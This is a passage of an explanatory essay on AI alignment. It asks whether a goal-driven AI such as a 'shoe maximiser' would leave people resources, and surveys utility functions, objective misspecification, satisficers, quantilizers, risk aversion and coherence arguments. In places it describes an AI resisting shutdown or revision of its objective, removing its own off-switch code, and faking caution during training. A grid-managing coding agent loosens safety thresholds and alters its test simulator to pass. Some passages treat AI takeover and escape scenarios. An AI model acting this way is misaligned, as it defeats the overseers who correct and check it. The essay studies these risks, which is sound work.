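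In the simplest case, value rises in proportion to r. LessWrong's paperclip maximiser is like this, since the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first. Suppose a unit of resources adds 3 points if the AI spends it on shoes, 2 if it spends it on handbags and 1 if it spends it on people. Moving a unit from handbags to shoes gains one point, and moving one from people to shoes gains two, however many shoes there are already. The AI therefore spends all 10,000 units on shoes.

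This AI cares about people in the sense that it would rather have a world of happy people than an empty one, but it never acts on that preference because shoes are always a better use of resources. It behaves exactly as Yudkowsky predicts, and a hundred more goals would change this only if one of them offered a better return than shoes. Real resources are less interchangeable than these units, so the best use of farmland might differ from the best use of iron. Even so, people would keep their farmland only if feeding them were the best use of it by the AI's scoring.

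Now suppose that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If w is the weight of a goal, let the AI's utility be the sum of w·log(r) over all its goals. An extra unit spent on a goal then adds about w/r. If this amount were higher for one goal than for another, the AI could gain by moving a unit between them, so it does best when w/r is the same for every goal. This means that each goal gets a share in proportion to its weight:

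r = 10,000 × w ÷ (the sum of all the weights).

If human welfare is one of a hundred goals with equal weights, people get 100 units. The number of goals matters here because each new goal reduces the share left for the others. Still, 1 per cent of everything a superintelligence could reach would be far more than humanity has ever had.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the logarithm. As r approaches zero, log(r) falls without limit, so an AI with this utility function would always leave people something, however little weight it gave them. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce a function with that property.

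In the last case, each goal has a maximum value that it approaches but never quite reaches. Its value is 1 − e^(−r/k), where k is the amount of resources that brings it to about 63 per cent of the maximum. People need relatively little, so let k be 1 for human welfare and 1,000 for shoes. If h is the number of units for people and s the number for shoes, the AI maximises

(1 − e^(−h)) + (1 − e^(−s/1,000)), where h + s = 10,000.

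An extra unit adds e^(−h) if it goes to people and e^(−s/1,000) ÷ 1,000 if it goes to shoes. At the best division these are equal, so

h = ln(1,000) + s/1,000 ≈ 6.9 + s/1,000.

This gives about 17 units to people and 9,983 to shoes. People get less than 0.2 per cent of the resources, but human welfare reaches more than 99.99999 per cent of its maximum value. The value from shoes ends up very slightly further from its maximum, even though shoes get nearly all the resources.

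The same AI would divide a smaller amount quite differently.

| Total resources | For people | For shoes | Human welfare, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 7 | 93 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 9,983 | More than 99.99999% |

The AI has the same goals in every row. It seems to care only about people when it has 5 units, but its spending might make it look like a shoe maximiser when it has 10,000. People do best in the row where the AI spends the smallest fraction of its units on them.

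The number of goals matters much less than whether one of them is really about people and how quickly extra resources lose their value to the AI. Yudkowsky's claim holds for any number of goals if none concerns people, or if value rises in proportion to resources and the AI gets a better return from using them on something other than people. Otherwise, one additional goal can take people from getting nothing to getting nearly everything they need.

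### How little concern would be enough

In the last example, the AI gave human welfare and shoes the same maximum value. Suppose instead that the maximum for human welfare is a thousandth of the maximum for shoes. People would still get about 10 units, enough to bring human welfare to more than 99.99 per cent of its maximum. If the fraction were a millionth, they would get about 3 units, and human welfare would reach 95 per cent of its maximum. People would get nothing only if the fraction were below about one in 22 million, because the first unit for people would then add less value than the last unit for shoes.

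These results depend on extra spending adding less and less value for shoes as well as for human welfare. If every unit spent on shoes added a thousandth of a point without limit, an AI that gave human welfare a maximum value of 1 point would spend 6.9 units on people, however much it had in total. If that maximum were a thousandth of a point or less, the AI would spend nothing on people.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* answers a version of Christiano's point that an AI would give up very little by sparing us. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for the Earth, it would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he won't send you that just because he can afford it.

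The analogy works only for an AI with no concern for people, because a billionaire who cared about you even slightly might well send the $77.

Diminishing value can also prevent the rapid swamping that Thorstad describes. Suppose the AI could spend 1,000 units on shoes while people stayed in control, and 10,000 if it took over. If shoes have a maximum value of 1, as before, taking over raises their value from 0.63 to almost 1. A dislike of disempowering people would be enough to stop the AI if it counted for 0.4 points. If each unit instead added a thousandth of a point without limit, the AI would gain 9 points from taking over, and still more if it could reach other planets.

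An AI that didn't care about people might still prefer a deal to a fight. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI with an even chance of taking over. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, and failure would leave it with nothing, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of everything. If extra resources are worth less and less to it, a much smaller offer is enough. The shoe-making AI whose utility levels off with k = 1,000 would accept about 700 of the 10,000 units. It would have to believe that people would keep their side of the bargain, and people would need enough control over the resources to make the offer.

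In most of these examples, the AI decides how much people get. An AI that kept everyone comfortable on 17 units would have disempowered humanity while getting a nearly perfect score on human welfare. Whether its goal would weigh against this depends on how that goal defines human welfare.

### Caring about some of what people value

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the hope of a small share is realistic. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The calculations above assume the first kind of AI, so people flourish once they have enough resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second kind is much more likely.

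In one thought experiment, an AI shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. This outcome isn't presented as likely, since engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could presumably avoid the mistake. It is an extreme case that shows how much a single omission might spoil.

An AI's other goals could also distort its concern for people. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the chance, they would probably get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive. In the same way, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first make some changes to us. Even a goal like "free people getting what they want" is open to many interpretations. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish anyone makes for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might decide that all living things count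 as people almost equally, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. The scenarios show convincingly that an AI could "care a little about people" in many ways, most of which we wouldn't like. It is less clear how often training would produce one of the bad versions.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens if a goal leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, and more of each is always better. The features compete for limited resources, and the AI's objective covers only some of them.

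Their main example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and an outcome's true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. The figures below show one way this could go if the website starts with plenty of variety and well-being and none of the four can fall below zero.

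| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| In the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves things, because the website had too little revenue and quality. The designers would have good reason to be pleased. But the AI's score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall.

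As long as a feature that the AI ignores is above its minimum, the AI can reduce it slightly and use the resources to raise a feature that it counts. The process can therefore settle only where every ignored feature is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of value you choose. Second, at least one ignored feature must be able to fall low enough.

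The theorem requires only that the AI ignores something, so an objective that covers 99 of 100 features can fail in the same way as one that covers a single feature. Diminishing value doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example, human welfare came extremely close to its maximum with 17 units but never quite stopped rising. If the AI's measure of welfare included food and health but left out freedom, and people's freedom used up any resources, the AI would take all of their freedom for a gain of less than one part in ten million.

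This argument is much stronger than the claim that an AI with strange goals would do strange things, but it holds only if the features the AI ignores compete with the ones it optimises. If people's freedom used up nothing the AI needed for its goal, the AI would have no reason to reduce it. The model also assumes that the AI keeps optimising as far as it can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the AI to leave every feature its objective omits as it was, so that any rise in its score is a real improvement. This is difficult if nobody can list the omitted features. The other is for people to revise the AI's objective regularly, each time giving it the features they currently care about most. This works in the model if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires the AI to allow the revisions, and an AI with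 a settled goal would have an instrumental reason to prevent them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to provide to make an objective safe. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise its score and make a disastrous blackout more likely. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would be fairly safe, because causing this much damage takes skill.

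Designers could forbid these two tricks, but there would be too many others to list. Roughly, the theorem is that a safe objective needs at least

K ÷ p

bits of information about what the designers want. K grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. If K is 1,000 bits and p is one in a million, the designers need to supply at least a billion bits. One safe outcome is not enough, because it will probably turn out to be unachievable, so they need to identify about a million. In the grid example, a complete description of a single outcome might take terabytes.

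The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is a large assumption, since anyone who knows that people dislike one blackout can guess that they would dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes, where all the outcomes in a group are equally good. They argue that the amount of information would still be enormous, but their argument requires that either all the outcomes in a group are achievable or none are. A group as broad as "everyone stays alive and free" wouldn't meet this requirement, because some version of it is nearly always achievable. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an AI that knows people's preferences only case by case than for one that can generalise about them.

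They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information lets designers construct an objective that leaves them better off than without the AI, provided they limit how hard the AI optimises. The recommendation system was similarly useful until it optimised too hard.

### Whether slightly wrong values lose nearly everything

An AI might have nearly the whole range of human values, with each one slightly wrong. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that some small changes to it would make the future almost worthless. His examples include removing boredom, so that people repeat one ideal experience for ever, and removing consciousness, so that a civilisation seems to flourish but nobody in it feels anything.

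Carlsmith examines this idea in *An even deeper atheism*. As he reconstructs the argument, a slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one in every situation anyone has met. But a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the correlation may break down. If it does, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function will be no better, by the right one, than an outcome picked at random. A random arrangement of all the matter in the universe will almost certainly contain nothing that people value.

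Carlsmith says that this argument isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the connection breaks down. The connection can't break down if the error is small everywhere. Suppose that, for every possible outcome, the AI's utility function differs from the right one by at most ε. The outcome that the AI chooses can then be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε. Slightly wrong values are therefore disastrous only if they are very wrong about some outcomes that the AI can bring about.

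The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, has observed that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific sorts of "slightly different" values. A value system that places no value on consciousness leaves out an entire feature, as the recommendation system did. One that values consciousness but gives music a little too much weight is also slightly wrong, but it would probably lead to a pleasant future with a lot of music.

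Carlsmith also asks whether people's values are fragile in relation to one another. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated perfect experiences, or one that people spent in machines that simulate a good life. Yudkowsky seems to think such futures would be worthless, which would make these friends little better than paperclip maximisers from his point of view. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may agree about most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But if each group could redesign the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate towards opposite ends of the map.

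If the argument for fragility is sound, it seems to apply to almost everyone. People might come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith notes that this is a substantial empirical claim nobody has defended properly. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under extreme optimisation, and an AI's values might also be close enough.

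People with different values live together fairly well, partly because none has the power to rearrange the universe. Carlsmith therefore suggests that some of the problem comes from an imbalance of power and would arise with any agent, human or artificial, that could do as it liked. An AI with many goals, including a slightly mistaken concern for people, would be much less dangerous if others could stop it when it went wrong.

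Dividing power among several AIs would not be enough to protect people. Carlsmith imagines a world where maximisers of staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies trade and fight with each other. If a shoe maximiser, a handbag maximiser and a clock maximiser shared the Earth, they might agree on how to divide the farmland, but none would have a reason to leave any of it to people.

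## Whether the AI would ever have enough

The shoe, handbag and clock maximisers that divide up the farmland would each keep seeking more of it, because none has a goal it could complete. Critics reply that real agents stop once they have enough, and it seems easy to build an AI that does too, for example by asking it to make exactly one million shoes.

### Exactly one million shoes

Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the AI might keep going even after it has made enough shoes. A reasonable AI never assigns zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or some of the shoes may have fallen apart. It therefore always expects to do slightly better by counting again than by stopping. An AI with this modest goal could keep building counting equipment, and power stations to run it, to everyone else's detriment.

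Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it has made exactly a million sound shoes and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected utility is then just the probability that it has succeeded. It has finished the job and is 99.9 per cent sure of the result. If each recount finds and corrects half of the remaining mistakes, the probability of success after n recounts is

1 − 0.001 ÷ 2ⁿ.

One recount raises the probability to 99.95 per cent, and a second raises it to 99.975 per cent. The tenth recount adds only about one in a million, but the AI would gain nothing by stopping. The probability never reaches 1, because no finite amount of evidence removes a doubt completely.

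This result depends on the AI losing nothing by checking. Bostrom stated that condition in 2012, in an earlier version about an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a LessWrong post about the passage, quotes him as saying that such an AI could acquire resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Suppose the AI loses 0.0001 points each time it recounts. The third recount adds 0.000125 points, but the fourth adds only 0.0000625, so the AI stops after three. Because each recount adds half as much as the one before, the AI would stop after 19 even if it lost only a billionth of a point each time.

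It is difficult to penalise the AI for everything it uses. An AI that is penalised for using electricity but not land will find ways of checking that take up a lot of land. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the penalty would also have to apply to any agents the AI creates to act on its behalf, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by building a second machine to do the counting.

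A deadline limits how long further work is useful. If the goal is to make a million shoes by Friday, a recount on Saturday is useless because the AI can no longer correct any mistake it finds. Until Friday it still maximises its chance of success, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off on Thursday, but it can seize only so much in a few days. "As soon as possible" sets no such limit. The AI that had to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible could keep checking afterwards that the carton really contained milk, since a late delivery would still be better than none.

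A goal that repeats, such as making a million shoes every year, gives the AI a lasting reason to keep running. But if it seized the power grid to recount this year's shoes, people might fight back and ruin next year's production. An AI that thought this more likely than a miscount would leave the grid alone. This is less reassuring if the AI is too powerful for people to disrupt its production.

Developers have good reason to set limited goals, since customers mostly want particular jobs done by a certain date and within a budget. These goals answer the checking argument fairly well if the AI really has them. But training may produce an AI whose goal has no deadline, even if its instructions include one.

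### Agents that accept good enough

Bostrom acknowledged that an AI with a special kind of motivation might stop. The simplest candidate is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a set threshold. In an invented example, a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a million shoes.

| Plan | Chance of a million shoes | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
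| Run the factory as usual | 80% | No |
| Add a night shift | 96% | Yes |
| Buy a second factory | 99% | Yes |
| Seize the world's leather and electricity | 99.99% | Yes |

A maximiser has to choose the plan that scores highest, however extreme it is. A satisficer can accept any plan that meets its threshold, but it could still choose the extreme one, because the threshold rules out only plans that score too low. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, it will probably do something ordinary, such as adding a night shift, since ordinary plans are usually easier to think of. If it picks in some other way, it might choose the extreme plan. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI that doesn't maximise would be under less pressure to find bizarre plans, but he says this isn't enough by itself, because a plan can score adequately on the AI's measure and still be bad for people.

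The threshold also matters less as the task gets harder. If the company asks for a trillion shoes, seizing the world's leather may be the only plan that is good enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes an agent that picks at random among acceptable plans, perhaps favouring "do nothing", but maximises its chance of success when no plan is acceptable. This agent has a reason to turn itself into a full maximiser whenever it falls short of the threshold.

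Programmers could instead add a line of code that switches the AI off once it is 99 per cent sure of success. The post's author points out that this avoids a regress, because the code runs as soon as the AI is 99 per cent sure and the AI doesn't need to know that it is. Another commenter replies that an AI able to rewrite itself would probably remove the line if it still maximised in every other respect.

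A satisficer might also delegate its task to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. An AI built to make as many shoes as possible, for example, would almost certainly meet a target of one million. A satisficer is still a different agent from the shoe maximiser, and often a useful one, but its designers would have to specify which of the adequate plans are acceptable to them.

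### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

MIRI wrote that post to announce a paper that its researcher Jessica Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, uses ordinary human behaviour as the standard for which plans are too strange. It works in four steps.

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, which gives each action a probability. This might be the probability that a human manager would choose it.
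2. Rank the actions by expected utility, which here means the expected number of shoes.
3. Keep the best fraction of the distribution, q, and discard the rest. If q is 0.01, this is the best 1 per cent.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Let D(a) be the original probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The remaining actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The discarded actions get a probability of zero. For every action, therefore,

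Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q.

Adding this up over all the actions that could lead to a disaster gives the same limit for the disaster itself, which becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the original distribution. If a human manager would cause it one time in a million, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 causes it at most

0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one time in 10,000. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan is among the best 1 per cent. A maximiser has no such limit. If the disastrous plan yields the most shoes, the maximiser picks it every time.

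The designers need only be confident that ordinary behaviour rarely causes a disaster, even if they don't know what the disaster would be. Likewise, if human managers hardly ever hand the job over to a maximiser, the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either.

A rough version, which is easy to build, draws 100 plans from a system that imitates people, estimates how many shoes each would yield, and carries out the best one. The AI can choose a one-in-a-million plan only if that plan is among the 100, so the chance that it does is again at most one in 10,000.

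The protection reduces performance. Suppose a manager's plans yield anything from one to two million shoes, with every amount equally likely, except for one plan in a million that yields far more and ruins the world.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average yield, leaving out the ruinous plan | Highest chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,950,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,995,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
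| 0.0001 | 1,999,950 | 1 in 100 |

Most of the gain comes from discarding the worst nine-tenths of the plans. Each further reduction in q greatly increases the possible risk and adds very few shoes. The AI is also very unlikely to do anything brilliant that no manager would think of. A shoe company might accept this, but a laboratory that wanted a cure nobody had imagined probably wouldn't.

The guarantee also weakens when the AI makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and a manager makes each one time in 100, and so makes all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 that treats each decision separately could make each choice every time, which would make the disaster certain. Quantilizing the whole series of decisions at once restores the limit of one in 10,000, but the AI then needs a good model of how people behave over the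 whole series.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified another condition for the guarantee: an action can be much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. If ordinary plans have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, and these cancel out on average, the quantilizer might keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones. In that case, only an AI that simply copies people has any guarantee.

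Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, a player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table for ever, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three games, agents that maximised the flawed score did badly by the true one, and quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing did better. One quantilizer, in a game about a hopping robot, also did much better than an agent that simply copied the recordings, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. The experiments support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximising, but give little evidence that it is more useful than imitation.

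Of all these designs, the quantilizer comes closest to answering the thought experiment, because it can have the same utility function as the shoe maximiser and still be fairly safe. The danger in the story comes both from wanting shoes and from searching for the very best plan. It is unclear whether anyone will build a quantilizer, since *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A company that could earn more by making q smaller would also be under constant pressure to do so.

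### Forbidding certain means

Some people won't steal however much they could gain. An AI could follow a similar rule by discarding every plan that involves theft before it ranks the others. This is different from ranking all the plans and giving theft a large penalty. In the shutdown decision, an AI that gave some weight to people still resisted when the gain was large enough. With a rule against resisting, it would have accepted shutdown however large the gain.

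A shoe maximiser with such a rule would still make as many shoes as the rule allowed. If it couldn't take farmland without the owners' consent, it might bankrupt them so that they had to sell. Yudkowsky favours having the AI search only a set of approved plans, rather than all plans except those on a banned list. This seems safer, because the AI becomes less useful if the designers forget to approve something, but may become dangerous if they forget to ban something.

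Rules also have to deal with risk. Any lorry that delivers shoes might kill someone, so an AI that accepted no chance of killing anyone could never make a delivery. Its designers could allow each journey a risk below one in a million, but a million journeys at that level of risk would probably kill somebody. If the limit applies to all the journeys together, the AI has to weigh one journey against another, because each uses up some of the total risk allowed.

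An AI that obeys such rules is much closer than the shoe maximiser to what developers say they want. Forethought loosely describes AI companies' current aim as making systems that follow instructions within constraints. If the constraints work, critics have a good reason to call the thought experiment unrealistic.

Recent evidence on that point is mixed. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices between a certain result and a gamble with even odds, sometimes as bare numbers and sometimes in realistic stories. Many of the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave surprisingly little weight to legal or moral constraints in the stories and treated the choices as arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to the details. The researchers warn that answers about gambles may not predict what a model does when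 it acts for itself. Still, the results are a reason to test whether a model follows its rules when it would gain by breaking them.

### Disliking risk

An agent is risk-averse if it would take a guaranteed amount over a gamble that pays more on average. Someone who takes a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk-averse, because the gamble pays $50 on average.

To make AIs willing to take a modest payment instead of trying to seize power, Forethought recommends training them to behave roughly as if their utility were

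1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is their wealth in dollars. With this function, $1,000 is worth 0.99995 points and the whole universe is worth at most 1. Suppose again that the AI has an even chance of taking over and will get nothing if it fails. Trying is then worth about 0.5. If people offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay, cooperating is worth more when

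0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, or x > 100 × ln(51) ≈ 393.

About $394 is enough for the AI. Forethought converts this into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. A far less cautious AI, whose utility levels off 10,000 times more slowly, would need about $3.94 million.

The idea of making AIs risk-averse is older than the current models. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined an AI that could either cooperate for a reward or try to escape from its box, which it thought would give it an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe. With Forethought's utility function, this AI would cooperate for $161 if it was certain of being paid, but no reward would be large enough if it was less than 80 per cent sure. Risk aversion therefore gives little protection against an AI that is almost certain to win. Forethought accepts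 this, and hopes that people can make deals with weaker AIs first and pay them to help with safety research.

Strictly speaking, this AI never has enough, because every extra dollar still adds something. If it could take everything without risk, it would. It also wants something different from the shoe maximiser. A rational, well-informed AI that wants as many shoes as possible, and can turn each extra dollar into the same number of shoes, has to be neutral about financial risk. Forethought therefore expects that training an AI to be risk-averse would change its final goals, or at least how much it values having more of the same thing.

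Making an AI risk-averse could have bad effects of its own. A very risk-averse AI puts great weight on avoiding the worst outcomes. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and tries to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something even worse. It recommends combining risk aversion with respect for rules and instructions.

Developers can apparently train this trait to some extent. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk in low-stakes choices. When the stakes were astronomically high, the original model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 per cent of the time, and the best training method raised this to about 67 per cent.

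In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be risk-averse using a written description of their character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Google's two Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly as described, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less. In one set of tests, the larger Gemma model became too timid and turned down every gamble it should have accepted. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

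None of these models had a real opportunity to seize power. A model that chooses cautiously when asked about enormous sums might choose differently if it could get them. Forethought also concedes that an ambitious AI already hiding its goals could pretend to be cautious during training.

A company might lose little by making its AI risk-averse. Forethought points out that hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and use bonuses to get them to take bigger risks with the fund's. But many recent models have moved towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues offered OpenAI's models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated this as equivalent to 7.57 tokens for certain, GPT-5.1 to 9.29, and GPT-5.6 to 9.49, which counts as neutral on the researchers' scale. They found that newer models are more likely to calculate the average result of each option and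 choose the highest, as a maximiser would. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, so a more capable model need not be risk-neutral. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

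## Whether capable AI would pursue any goal consistently

A limited goal or a dislike of risk protects people only if the AI keeps to it. The shoe maximiser is likewise dangerous only because it pursues its goal consistently. An AI that made shoes one day, wrote poems the next and then sold its sewing machines would never cover the Earth in shoes. Critics point out that real minds are more like this AI than like the shoe maximiser. The usual reply is that inconsistency is wasteful, so a capable AI would have good reason to get rid of it.

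### Boots, trainers and sandals

Suppose an AI runs a factory that can make only one kind of shoe at a time. It would rather make trainers than boots, sandals than trainers, and boots than sandals. The factory is making boots when an engineer offers to convert it to trainers for $1,000. The engineer then offers to convert it to sandals for another $1,000, and after that back to boots for $1,000 more. The AI accepts each offer because it prefers the new shoe to the one it is making. It is now making boots again but has lost $3,000, and it would lose another $3,000 each time the engineer repeated the three offers.

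Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can represent the AI's circular preferences. Trainers would need a higher number than boots, sandals a higher number than trainers, and boots a higher number than sandals, so boots would need a higher number than themselves.

Yudkowsky gives the same argument with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps and ends up with mushroom again. He notes that this doesn't show which topping is best. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would stop the loss. Likewise, an AI could become consistent by settling on a goal that people would hate.

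An AI that knew all the engineer's offers in advance could escape by thinking ahead. It would see that converting to sandals would lead it to pay for boots again. Since it prefers trainers to boots, it would accept the first offer and refuse the second. But in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a series of offers in which thinking ahead doesn't help. In a version for the factory, the AI knows from the start that the engineer will make these three offers in order.

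| Offer | If the AI accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays $1,000, keeps making boots and gets no more offers | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It switches to sandals for free and gets no more offers | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It switches to trainers for free | It keeps making boots for free |

The AI reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept offer 3, because it prefers trainers to boots. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to trainers, and it prefers sandals to trainers, so it would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore lead to sandals. If it prefers boots to sandals by more than $1,000, it accepts offer 1 and pays to keep making boots, which it could have done for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars in this way.

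Yudkowsky extends the argument from the order of an agent's preferences to their strength. He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. It would be wasteful to spend $1 million on a transplant that saves one person while refusing to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. Apart from complications with very large purchases, the administrator's choices must be consistent with a single price per life. Otherwise, moving money from one purchase to another would save more people. Similar arguments about gambles lead to the rule of maximising expected utility.

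He acknowledges that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But an AI much cleverer than people might make only mistakes that people couldn't spot, so it would still look consistent to them.

### Whether any behaviour counts as consistent

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that maximising expected utility does not imply having a goal in the ordinary sense. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A situation here includes the whole history of the world so far. Every agent maximises its own function of this kind, even a robot that only lies on the floor and twitches.

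The factory AI's behaviour also maximises some utility function, perhaps one that favours making boots, then trainers, then sandals, then boots again, even at a cost of $3,000. Grace's reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), compares this to paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't tell us whether it will take anyone's farmland.

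Gustafsson rejects this kind of redescription. He would count two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other, because otherwise no sequence of choices would be irrational. This rule is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a robot that twitches or an AI that cares about the exact order of its own actions.

Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls his argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between consistency and goals. Grace describes one such connection. She points out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas people worried about AI need to know what is likely. The pressure to be consistent could make some behaviour much more common without making any other behaviour impossible.

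She also distinguishes an agent's behaviour from what is going on inside it. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could suppose it wanted exactly this sequence. But if the program really wants a good membership and more money, and has weighed them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its designers and users also have a reason to change it, and it may lose to more consistent competitors.

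Grace expects these changes to make agents pursue goals more forcefully. An agent that sometimes works for something and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently does one or the other, just as a company achieves less if three chief executives with different plans keep replacing one another. A program that values money and gym membership inconsistently is more likely to settle on a consistent exchange rate between them than to come to favour one exact series of purchases.

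She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, though software may be easier to change than people. Her reply therefore only partly answers Shah's objection. It gives a reason to expect AIs to become more consistent, but not to expect any particular AI to become consistent enough to be dangerous.

### What the theorems prove

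In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI often cite as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else give up things it values and get nothing in return. He concluded that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

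- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

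The theorem is not about losing money. Some of the other theorems are about guaranteed losses, but they either restrict only the agent's beliefs or assume completeness from the start.

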